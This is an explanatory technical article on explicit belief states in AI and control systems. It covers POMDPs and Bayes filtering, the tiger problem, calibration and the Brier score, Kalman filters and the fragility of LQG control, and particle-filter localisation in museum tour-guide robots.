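# Explicit belief states in AI systems: hedging, delaying action and recovering from error

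## What a belief state is, and what it lets a system do

A belief state is a record of the situations a system might be in and how likely each one is, given everything the system has observed and done so far. The idea comes from control theory and operations research, and it matters wherever a machine has to act on facts it cannot observe directly. Those facts, such as a robot's position in a building or what a caller on a bad line wants, make up the hidden state. The system receives only observations, such as camera images or transcribed sentences, which are usually partial and sometimes wrong.

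A designer can have the system work out the most likely hidden state and act as though it were the true one. Such a best guess, passed on without its uncertainty, is called a point estimate. Alternatively, the system can keep the whole belief state (often just "the belief"), usually as a probability distribution, and use all of it to choose actions. A belief is explicit if other parts of the system, or a person, can read and use it. A neural network may also carry something like a belief implicitly, in its internal activations.

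*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot navigating a large office building. Its wheels sometimes overshoot and its sensors sometimes misidentify junctions. After a while, it may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, while allowing some chance that it is on the fifth.

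Suppose the robot's software is a pipeline in which each stage passes on a single answer. The perception stage outputs "northeast corner, fourth floor", and the route planner plans from there. If the robot is really on the seventh floor, the planner can't allow for it, because the perception stage has already discarded that possibility. If the perception stage instead passes on a distribution, say 50% for the fourth floor, 45% for the seventh and 5% for the fifth, the planner can compare actions across all three floors. It might send the robot to read a sign on the wall, which would be a waste of time if its position were certain.

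A point estimate loses nothing if the problem is separable, meaning that the system can first find the best model of the world and then use that model alone to choose the best action. *Acting with Reasoning*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives this definition. According to the textbook, most control problems are not separable.

### The model and the update

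The mathematics goes back to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström and his *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Operations researchers developed it and coined the name partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Kaelbling and colleagues carried it over into artificial intelligence. A POMDP is the standard model of acting over time when the state is hidden. It has a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations, together with a reward for each action in each state. It also has two sets of probabilities:

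- The transition model *T* gives the probability of the next hidden state, given the present one and the action.
- The observation model *O* gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, however the system got there.

Kaelbling and colleagues split the controller in two. A state estimator maintains the belief, and a policy (a rule that maps what the system knows or believes to an action) takes the belief as its input. The state estimator runs a Bayes filter, which carries the belief forward in two steps. Write *b*(*s*) for the present probability of state *s*, *a* for the action and *o* for the observation that follows. The filter first predicts:

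$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

and then corrects:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

For each possible new state, the prediction step adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching it. The correction step multiplies each result by the probability of the observation in that state, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

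A small example from the 1998 paper shows both steps. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is a goal that the agent (the program or robot doing the acting) can recognise. The other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, and moves east. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The agent then sees no goal, which rules out square 3. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total of 0.667 gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the probability of square 4 is 0.736, which locates the agent fairly well even though every square it has seen looked the same.

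Both steps are necessary. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left out the prediction step, which makes the belief wrong whenever the hidden state can change. When there are too many states to list, programs often represent the belief as a set of samples, a method called the particle filter.

### Why the belief is enough

If its models are right, a system can discard the record of its past actions and observations and keep only the belief. The belief is then a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the record would improve the decision. This follows from the Markov property, which says that what happens next depends only on the present state and the next action. The past therefore matters only for what it reveals about the present state, and the belief already contains all of that information. Two histories that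 lead to the same belief call for the same action.

Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that a summary must contain at least the information in the belief if a system can update it step by step and it predicts the state and the next observation as well as the full history does. The most probable state alone generally does not contain all of that information.

The result also lets a planner treat the belief as the state and look for the best action for each belief, because the agent has access to its own belief but not to the hidden state. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation, so practical systems approximate.

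### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that researchers still use as a test. An agent stands before two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, losing 1 point each time, and it hears the growl from the correct side with probability 0.85.

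The simplest version ends as soon as the agent opens a door, and counts later rewards in full. If the agent thinks a door safe with probability *p*, opening that door is worth

$$10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$$

Opening at once, with *p* = 0.5, is worth −45. Opening only breaks even when *p* reaches about 0.91.

Suppose the agent listens once and hears a growl on the left. The tiger does not move while the agent listens, so the prediction changes nothing, and the correction gives

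$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15} = 0.85$$

for the tiger being on the left. The right-hand door is now worth 110 × 0.85 − 100 = −6.5, or −7.5 with the cost of listening. This is what a best-guess pipeline gets. Its first stage turns the growl into "tiger on the left" and its second stage opens the other door. The guess is the best one available, and acting on it still loses money on average.

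If a second growl also comes from the left, the belief rises to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225) = 0.970. If it comes from the right, the two growls cancel and the belief is back at 0.5. So the order of the growls is irrelevant, and so is their number. All that counts is the lead, the number of growls on one side minus the number on the other. With a lead of *n* the probability that the tiger is on the leading side is

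$$P_n = \frac{0.85^n}{0.85^n + 0.15^n}$$

The histories "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give left a lead of two, so they leave the agent with the same belief of 0.970. This illustrates how the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history.

Evaluating the rule "listen until one side leads by *n*" also requires the average number of listens. Each listen moves the count towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. The count stops *n* ahead on the true side with probability *P*ₙ and *n* ahead on the wrong side otherwise, so the average final lead for the true side is *n*(2*P*ₙ − 1). Dividing this by 0.7 gives the expected number of listens. For a lead of two, that is 2 × 0.9396/0.7 = 2.68.

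| Lead before opening | Probability the door is safe | Value of opening | Average listens | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45.00 | 0 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.50 | 1.00 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 2.68 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.40 | 4.24 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 9.89 | 5.70 | +4.2 |

Waiting for a lead of three growls is best. It earns nearly 13 points more than opening a door after the first growl, with the same hearing accuracy and the same doors. A planner that receives only "left" or "right" cannot follow this rule, because it receives "left" whether the probability of left is 0.85 or 0.9945.

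Listening here is a case of delay. The agent puts off a commitment because it expects the evidence it gathers meanwhile to improve the outcome by more than waiting reduces it. The value of information is the expected gain in a decision's outcome from making an observation before deciding. For an agent that must open a door, hearing one growl first raises the expected outcome from −45 to −6.5, a gain of 38.5, while the act of listening subtracts 1.

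The value of later growls is harder to calculate. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68. If the agent had to open a door straight after the next growl, that growl would be worth nothing, because even a contrary one would leave the belief at 0.85 and the agent would open the same door. The growl has value because the agent can keep listening if the growl is contrary. With that option included, listening at a lead of two is worth about 7.8, after subtracting the 1 point that each growl takes off the reward. At a lead of three, listening is no longer worthwhile. Opening is worth 9.40 and certainty would be worth 10, so even perfect knowledge would add only 0.6, which is less than the point lost by listening.

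The answer is different in the original problem, where the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, the game goes on, and later rewards count for less. The best rule that Kaelbling and colleagues found is to wait for a lead of two. A simple calculation suggests why. Counting the opening as a step, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step, and waiting for three earns about 0.98. The extra listening delays the next round, which loses more reward than the added accuracy gains. Kaelbling and colleagues also found that when listening is only 65% accurate, the lead has to be five. How long to delay depends on the sensor and on what else the agent could be doing, so a good waiting time is hard to fix in advance.

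A planner that has worked out a policy can often compress it into a small diagram of nodes and arrows. In their solution, the diagram is little more than a counter of the lead. An agent that follows the diagram behaves optimally without computing a probability, so good behaviour under uncertainty does not prove that a system holds an explicit belief.

### Recovering and hedging

An agent recovers from error when it returns to a correct belief and a suitable action after favouring a wrong hypothesis. In 15% of games the first growl comes from the wrong side, and the agent's belief in the wrong hypothesis rises to 0.85. One growl from the true side brings it back to 0.5, and further growls from that side push it lower. Under the lead-of-three rule, an agent that starts with a misleading growl still opens the safe door about 97% of the time. The best-guess pipeline opens the wrong door after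 that first growl. If it waited but stored only its current guess, it still could not weigh a contrary growl, because it would have no record of how strongly the evidence supported the guess. It could only keep its guess or switch sides, and both are wrong when the belief should be 0.5.

To hedge is to choose an action that is acceptable under several possible states, even if it is best under none. The tiger problem needs another action to allow this, so suppose there is also an exit that gives a reward of 2 wherever the tiger is. Opening the door away from the tiger gives 10, so a planner that assumes one state at a time will never take the exit. But if an agent assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on one side and cannot listen again, opening the opposite door has an expected reward of −6.5, so the exit is better. It remains better until that probability passes about 0.93.

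The agent must choose between hedging, by taking the exit, and delaying, by listening for growls. If listening for each growl reduces its reward by 1, the agent should listen, since that is worth 5.2. If each growl reduces the reward by 3, it should leave at once.

The system uses the same calculation to evaluate opening, listening and leaving. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between acting on the world and gathering information, because in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask for directions also delays a robot, and driving into a wall also reveals that the corridor is a dead end.

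### How an explicit belief goes wrong

The correction step multiplies, so evidence alone cannot raise a probability of zero. Suppose the designer is sure that the tiger cannot be behind the right-hand door and enters a probability of 0. After ten growls in a row from the right, the filter has multiplied 0 by 0.85 ten times, and once it divides by the total, it still returns a belief of exactly 1 in the left. If the designer had entered one in a million instead, eight growls in a row from the right would have brought the belief to about even. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the precaution of keeping such small probabilities Cromwell's rule. A hypothesis at zero can regain probability only through the prediction step, if the transition model allows the world to change into that state. The same problem arises whenever one stage passes only a point estimate to the next, because the next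 stage in effect receives all the other hypotheses at zero.

When an observation has probability zero under every hypothesis still open, the correction formula divides by zero. Chattopadhayay and Halder's software logs the event and flags it for a human operator, because either the model is wrong or the environment has produced something outside the list of possible observations.

The zero is an extreme case of misspecification, an error in the assumed models, such as omitting a possibility or overestimating a sensor's reliability. Suppose the agent assumes 85% accuracy and the true figure is 65%. At a lead of three, its stated belief is 99.5%, but the tiger is on the leading side only 86% of the time. The agent expects to earn 5.2 a game but loses about 12 on average. If the growls instead carry no information and come from either side at random, the count still reaches a lead of three after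 nine listens on average. The agent then opens a door with 99.5% confidence but is right only half the time. Its average result is −54, which is worse than if it had opened a door without listening.

More data does not fix this. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) contrasts errors in the starting belief, whose influence shrinks as evidence accumulates, with errors in the observation model, which are more troublesome. In the tiger example, two growls from the true side are enough to overturn a starting belief of 0.9 in the wrong one. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in large samples, the uncertainty still narrows around the best-fitting model even when no available model is right. The filter's arithmetic is correct throughout, so someone has to compare the belief with outcomes to detect the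 error.

### Calibration and the Brier score

That comparison is a test of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. A system is calibrated if the claims to which it assigns 80% probability are true about 80% of the time. The agent with the 65% sensor fails the test because the claims to which it assigns 99.5% are true 86% of the time.

The measure most often used comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked for a score that a forecaster could not improve by misreporting his own opinion. Applied to a belief, the score takes each possible state, subtracts 1 from its probability if the state was the true one and 0 if it was not, squares the result, and adds up:

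$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{s} \bigl(b(s) - \mathbf{1}[s = s^{*}]\bigr)^2$$

Here *s*\* is the true state, and the bracket is 1 when *s* is that state and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over many occasions, and lower is better. On a single occasion, certainty in the true state scores 0, certainty in a false one scores 2, and a 50:50 belief over two doors scores 0.5. When there are two outcomes, many authors keep only one of the two terms, which halves every figure, so comparing scores across papers requires checking which version each one uses.

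Overstating confidence worsens an agent's expected Brier score, where lower is better. After one growl, an agent that reports its belief of 0.85 scores 0.255 on average, while one that rounds up to certainty scores 0.30. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) describes the general property, which statisticians call strict propriety: the expected score is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He reported a series of 85 rain forecasts in which it rained on only half of the occasions when forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more.

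A low score is not quite the same thing as good calibration, however. An agent that never listens and always reports 50:50 is perfectly calibrated, and useless. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the average frequency of rain every day. The score separates the two qualities. For the one-term version, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives

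$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it measures miscalibration and should be small. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between cases that received different probabilities, and should be large. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens overall, and is 0.25 for the tiger.

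The agent that always reports 50:50 has a reliability term of zero and a resolution of zero, so it scores 0.25. The agent that reports 0.85 after one growl also has a reliability term of zero, but its resolution is 0.1225, so it scores 0.1275. If it rounds 0.85 up to 1, its resolution stays the same and its reliability term rises to 0.0225, for a score of 0.15. This overconfident agent still scores better than the perfectly calibrated one that never listened. A system with a better Brier score may therefore be better calibrated, or it may only have more information.

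## When one best estimate is enough, and what carrying more costs

A controller can use a point estimate without losing performance in a large and useful class of control problems. In these problems, the system is linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, plus noise, and the sensor readings are also linear in the state. The noise is Gaussian, so it follows the bell curve. The penalty is quadratic, growing with the square of the distance from the target and the square of the command. Engineers call this linear–quadratic–Gaussian control, or LQG. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, trace it to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when engineers began using computers to find optimal controllers. They mention its use in the space programme and aircraft design, where good models were often available.

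### The Kalman filter

For LQG problems, the Bayes filter takes a compact form, the Kalman filter, because a mean and a covariance completely describe a Gaussian belief. The mean is the best guess, and the covariance describes how large the errors are likely to be and how errors in different quantities are correlated. For a single quantity, the covariance is the variance, which is the average squared error.

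Suppose a controller has to hold a cart at a mark on a rail. Let *m* be the estimated distance from the mark in centimetres and *P* the variance of that estimate. A command *u* moves the cart by *u*, random disturbances add a variance of *W*, and the position sensor has an error variance of *V*. The filter first predicts:

$$\bar m = m + u, \qquad \bar P = P + W$$

and then uses the reading *y* to correct:

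$$L = \frac{\bar P}{\bar P + V}, \qquad m' = \bar m + L\,(y - \bar m), \qquad P' = (1 - L)\,\bar P$$

The gain *L* determines how far the estimate moves towards the reading. If the estimate starts with a mean of 5 and a variance of 3, *W* and *V* are both 1, and the commanded move is −2, then the prediction has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The gain is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, and a reading of 4 moves the mean to 3.8 and cuts the variance to 0.8. With a much poorer sensor, say *V* = 12, the gain would be 0.25, and the same reading would move the mean only to 3.25 and leave a variance of 3.

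The formulas for the variance don't include the command or the reading, so the designer can compute every future variance before the cart moves. In this example, the variance after each reading and the gain both settle at about 0.62. From then on, the running controller needs to store only the mean and one fixed gain, which was calculated from the variance. If commands carry no penalty, a controller that took each reading as the true position would have an average squared distance of 2.0 from the mark, compared with 1.62 with the filter.

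### Why the mean is enough

Take the expected squared distance from the mark after the next move, where *x* is the true position and *w* the disturbance:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x + u + w)^2\bigr] = (m + u)^2 + P + W$$

The command appears only in the first term, so the best choice is *u* = −*m* whether the variance is 0.8 or 80. The same split holds over many steps, because commands do not change the later variances either. The total cost is the cost of steering the mean as though it were the true position, plus a remainder due to estimation error that no command can reduce.

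This property is certainty equivalence: the best controller treats the estimate as though it were the true state. The closely related separation principle allows the designer to solve the estimation problem and the control problem independently. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the controller:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + B u_t + L\,(y_t - C\hat x_t), \qquad u_t = -K\hat x_t$$

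The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* describe how the state evolves, how the command acts on it and what the sensors measure. The noise affects only the filter gain *L*, and the cost function affects only the control gain *K*. A designer whose sensors measured the state perfectly would use the same *K*, in a simpler controller called the linear–quadratic regulator (LQR).

The separation principle can hold without the Gaussian assumption. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves it for a starting belief of any shape, since the result depends on linearity and the quadratic cost. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends it to a wider class of noise. Gaussian noise mainly reduces the computation the filter needs. Without it, the mean is still enough to choose the command, but computing that mean may require the whole belief.

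### Where the mean is not enough

The best aim changes when errors in one direction are worse. If the mark is the edge of a platform, for example, stopping short might carry a penalty of 1 per centimetre and overrunning a penalty of 9. If the position error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a controller that aims for the edge incurs an average penalty of about 4.0. The best aim is 1.3 cm short of the edge, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of overrunning and lowers the average penalty to about 1.8. With a standard deviation of 3 cm, the best margin is 3.8 cm. This margin is a hedge whose size depends on the variance, but if the sensor's quality never changes, the designer can calculate it in advance and build it in.

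A fixed margin doesn't help when the belief has two peaks. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide is driving down a corridor 3 m wide, and an obstacle 1 m wide is centred either 1 m to the left of the centre line or 1 m to the right, with equal probability. The average position is on the centre line, where the obstacle can't be. A planner given this average will swerve about 1 m to one side and hit the obstacle half the time. A planner given only the likelier side does little better if the odds are 51 to 49. A planner given both positions can work out that the middle is clear in either case.

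This failure comes from the way errors are penalized, not from the shape of the belief. Suppose the robot were instead trying to stop near a charging point, equally likely to be 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right, and the penalty were the square of its distance from that point. Stopping in the middle would give a penalty of 1. Choosing a side would give 0 or 4, an average of 2, so the mean would be the right place to aim. The penalty for a collision is not quadratic, because it is zero for a near miss and large for a hit.

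Certainty equivalence also fails when commands affect what the controller will learn. Suppose the controller doesn't know which way the cart's motor is wired, so a command of *u* is equally likely to move the cart by *u* or by −*u*. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) studies a more general problem with this kind of unknown sign. In our example, the cart starts 10 cm from the mark, with perfect readings and no disturbances, and the penalty is the squared distance from the mark after each of two moves.

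- On average a command has no effect, so a controller that uses the mean sign stays put. It pays 100 twice, a total of 200, and learns nothing.
- A controller that guesses the sign and commands the full 10 cm ends up on the mark or 20 cm away. Its first move costs 200 on average, after which it knows the sign and can reach the mark.
- A controller that commands 1 cm ends up 9 or 11 cm away, which costs 101 on average. It then knows the sign too, and its second move takes it to the mark.

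The small test move adds 1 to the cost of the first step and saves 100 on the second. In 1960–61, Alexander Feldbaum described how commands can both steer a system and probe it, and named this dual control. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), adaptive controllers based on certainty equivalence do not explore, so they learn only as a by-product of steering. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) points out that a controller cannot find out what an actuator, such as a motor, does without using it. Rantzer's policy adds a random component to its commands while data are scarce, then becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller once it has enough.

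Bar-Shalom and Tse stated that, in linear systems with quadratic cost, one best estimate is enough (certainty equivalence holds) if and only if commands leave the covariance of the estimation error unchanged. A sensor that is more accurate near a beacon would violate this condition, because the controller could drive towards the beacon to get better measurements. Derpich and Yüksel later showed that the "only if" half is false by finding systems in which commands change the covariance but a certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts both the theorem and the correction.

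### Doyle's counterexample

All of this assumes that the model is right. When the LQR has access to the whole state, it tolerates large errors in the model. Bernhardsson and Åström give its gain margin as one half to infinity, which means the system stays stable even if the actuator has only half its assumed strength, or many times that strength. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that there is no guaranteed margin when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

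His example is an unstable system with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator, in which a single disturbance enters both state variables at once. The filter assumes that the actuator has a strength of 1, while the true strength is *m*. Let *q* be the weight on state errors in the cost and *σ* the size of the disturbance. The closed loop becomes unstable if *m* exceeds

$$1 + \frac{1}{\bigl(2+\sqrt{4+q}\bigr)\bigl(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\bigr)}$$

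With *q* and *σ* both at 1, an actuator 5.6% stronger than assumed is enough to make the system unstable. Larger values shrink this margin towards zero. The control engineer Sigurd Skogestad observes in *doyle counterexample*, an undated letter to Doyle, that small values hardly help either, because the margin for a stronger actuator can never exceed 6.25%.

The filter uses its model to predict the effect of every command. If the actuator is stronger than in the model, those predictions are wrong, and the controller bases its next commands on the resulting estimate. The filter's variance does not reveal the error. In the cart example, a reading of 24 instead of 4 would lie more than nine standard deviations from the predicted reading, yet the filter would move its mean to 19.8 and still report a variance of 0.8. An engineer therefore has to check the gaps between predicted and actual readings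 separately. When the model is right, these gaps are independent of one another and have a covariance that the designer can calculate (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026, *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*).

A controller can be fragile even without an explicit model. Venkataraman and Seiler converted Doyle's system to discrete time steps of 0.1 seconds, for which the optimal LQG controller fails if the actuator is 0.07% too strong. They then searched for a controller by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points, without building the model into the controller. The best one performed 8.3% worse than the optimum and failed if the actuator was 1.1% too strong. The fragility therefore comes from tuning a controller closely to one partially observed system, whichever design method is used. Adding random perturbations to the commands during training improved the margins but somewhat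 reduced performance.

Lee and colleagues find that learning to control a fragile system can also take a lot of data. In their variant of Doyle's example, cutting both the sensor noise and the penalty on commands to a quarter multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by about eight. Their lower bound applies to any learning method that produces a stabilising linear controller, so giving the controller a longer history of readings does not avoid it.

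How often this matters in practice is less clear. Skogestad notes that engineers now use LQG almost everywhere, repackaged as model predictive control, and that they seldom mention the problem. He compared several designs for Doyle's system, all with *q* = 1 where it applies:

| Design | Lowest stable actuator strength | Highest stable actuator strength |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, both state variables measured | 0.47 | no limit |
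| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, *σ* = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| LQG, disturbance at the actuator only, *σ* = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| LQG, disturbance at the actuator only, *σ* = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 |
| PID | 0.33 | no limit |

The design with *σ* = 10¹² recovers almost all of the LQR's tolerance. It assumes an unrealistically large disturbance at the actuator, so the filter gives little weight to its predictions and follows the sensor. An inaccurate noise model thus yields a safer controller than the supposedly accurate one. The PID controller has no belief state, since it computes its command from the measured error and the error's running total and rate of change. It tolerates wide variation in actuator strength but only 0.08 seconds of extra delay, compared with 0.27 seconds for the LQR.

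### How large a belief becomes

A Kalman filter takes little computation partly because a Gaussian belief grows slowly with the number of quantities it covers. For 20 quantities, it needs 20 means and 210 distinct entries in the covariance matrix. A general belief about 20 yes-or-no facts needs a probability for every combination of answers, or 2²⁰ (1,048,576) probabilities. Each further fact doubles that number, so 30 facts need about a billion.

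Choosing actions is harder still, because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two possible growls, a four-step plan has to cover 15 situations, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans. A five-step plan has to cover 31 situations, so there are about 600 trillion possible plans.

Algorithms can discard most of these plans, but they probably cannot avoid the growth in general. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the state is partly hidden. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Polynomial-time algorithms exist when the state is visible. The two also showed that unlimited computation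 in advance would most likely not help, because a machine would still lack the time or memory to carry out the optimal policy. Searching only for compact policies is somewhat easier, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places even that problem in a class that computer scientists believe is intractable.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether there is a policy whose expected reward exceeds a given amount. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, and it holds even if later rewards count for less.

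These results rule out a general solver that is both exact and fast, but they concern the worst case, so an engineer may still be able to build a good controller for a particular machine. Researchers have solved small problems like the tiger exactly. Discounting also makes approximation possible. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 95% as much as the one before, everything after step 200 adds at most 0.0007 to a possible total of 20, so a planner can ignore it. The planner still has to search the first 200 steps, and engineers rely on approximations to do that.

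### What approximate solvers give up

Factoring splits the belief into parts that the designer treats as independent. Twenty independent facts need only 20 probabilities, and four independent groups of five need 128. Factoring loses any dependence between the parts. Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of two doors is locked, but not which. A factored belief stores a 50% chance of being locked for each door, so it gives a 25% chance that both are locked. When the robot finds one door unlocked, the stored chance that the other is locked stays at 50%, although it should rise to 100%.

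When a system represents its belief with samples, as a particle filter does, the computation depends on the number of samples rather than the number of states. But the samples can miss unlikely states. A state with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from a thousand independent samples 37% of the time, and the planner then treats it as impossible.

Point-based solvers reduce the work of planning. The expected reward of any fixed plan is a straight-line function of the belief, such as 110*p* − 100 for opening a door in the tiger problem. An exact solver keeps every plan that is best for some belief, while a point-based solver picks a limited set of beliefs the system is likely to reach and keeps the best plan it finds for each. Such solvers have handled problems with millions of states, but if the system reaches a belief far from the chosen ones, it has to use a plan made for a different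 belief.

Tree-search solvers plan only for the current belief, while the system is running. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, draws a possible state from the belief, simulates a sequence of actions and observations from there, and records the total reward. It repeats this many times, trying the more promising actions more often, and then takes the action with the best average. It needs a simulator but no table of probabilities. But the machine has to stop and compute before every action, and a rare disaster that never comes up in the simulations has no effect on the choice. QMDP, a shortcut that needs less computation, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information first.

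## Robots that lose track of where they are

A robot driving through a building has a hidden state of only three numbers, which are its two coordinates on the floor and the direction it faces. Roboticists call estimating these numbers localisation. Two robot museum guides, RHINO and Minerva, had to do it for days at a time among crowds. *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that RHINO gave tours of the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days in mid-1997 and raised attendance by more than 50%. Minerva gave tours of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in 1998.

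The sensors on RHINO and Minerva could not detect glass cages, metal bars or staircases, so both robots used a map to avoid them. This worked only if the robot's estimated position on the map was accurate. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) reports that RHINO drove more than 18 km with one software-related collision. It hit an obstacle it could not sense when its position error slightly exceeded a safety margin of 30 cm. Minerva drove 44 km in 13 days.

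### A belief with several peaks

Many places in a building produce the same sensor readings. Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts with no idea of its position, detects a door, moves on and detects another. As a numerical example, suppose a looped corridor has ten equal stretches, with doors at stretches 2, 4 and 7. The sensor reports a door with probability 0.8 beside a door and 0.1 elsewhere.

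At the start, every stretch has a probability of 0.1. The first report of a door raises the probability of stretches 2, 4 and 7 to 0.26 each and lowers the others to 0.03. The robot then moves two stretches forward, and the sensor reports a door again. Of the three stretches with doors, only stretch 2 has another door two stretches ahead, so the probability of stretch 4 rises to 0.63, and no other stretch has more than 0.08.

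A tracker that stores only one position would have had to pick a door after the first report. If it had picked stretch 7, it would have placed the robot at stretch 9 after the move, where there is no door. It could then have treated the second report as a sensor error or moved its estimate back to the door at stretch 7, and both would have been wrong. It would have had no record that a start at stretch 2 explains both reports. A Kalman filter has the same problem because it represents the robot's position as a bell curve, which has only one peak. Fitted to the three doors, the curve would be centred between stretches 4 and 5. Fox and colleagues note that Kalman trackers follow a robot accurately from a known starting point but cannot find it again once they have lost it.

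RHINO stored its belief as a grid, with a probability for every small patch of floor and every direction. For a hall 30 m square, with cells of 15 cm and steps of 2 degrees, the grid holds 7.2 million probabilities. The computers of the time could not update them all in real time, so the program updated only those above a threshold. Once it had located the robot, it generally updated less than 5% of the grid, although the whole grid still took up memory.

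### Monte Carlo localisation

Dellaert, Fox and colleagues (1999), in *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, replaced the grid with a particle filter. Each particle is one complete guess at the robot's position and direction, and particles crowd together where the probability is high. The program repeats three steps:

1. It moves every particle by the distance the wheels report, adding a separate random error to each.
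2. It gives each particle a weight equal to the probability of the latest sensor reading if the robot were there.
3. It resamples, drawing a new set of the same size in which each particle's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. The program may draw the same particle several times.

The first two steps are the prediction and correction of the Bayes filter. Resampling moves the computer's effort towards the likelier positions.

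The looped corridor example also works with eight particles instead of ten exact probabilities, starting just after the first report of a door. The robot moves two stretches and the sensor reports a door. Random error leaves one particle a stretch short.

| Particle | Before the move | After the move | Weight | Share of total weight | Copies in one possible draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 (door) | 0.8 | 0.36 | 3 |
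| B | 2 | 4 (door) | 0.8 | 0.36 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| F | 7 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| G | 8 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| H | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Stretch 4 now has 73% of the weight, compared with 63% in the exact calculation, which ignored wheel slip. More particles would bring the filter's answer closer to the true belief.

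Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000), in *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, demonstrate the method in an office building, using 10,000 particles and a robot that measures distances by sonar. After the robot had driven about 2 m, most particles lay around two places that it could not tell apart because the layout was symmetrical. About 2 m later it entered a room, which broke the symmetry, and most of the particles gathered around its true position.

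In their tests, accuracy was best with between 1,000 and 5,000 particles. Very few particles gave a poor approximation, and with very many the computer was too slow to process every sensor reading. A grid would have needed 4 cm cells to match this accuracy, which was more than their best computers could handle.

### How resampling loses the true position

In the draw shown in the table, stretch 6 ends up with no particles, although the exact calculation gives it a probability of 0.08. If the robot is there, the filter is in the zero-probability trap by chance, even though no designer set the probability to zero. Roboticists call this particle deprivation.

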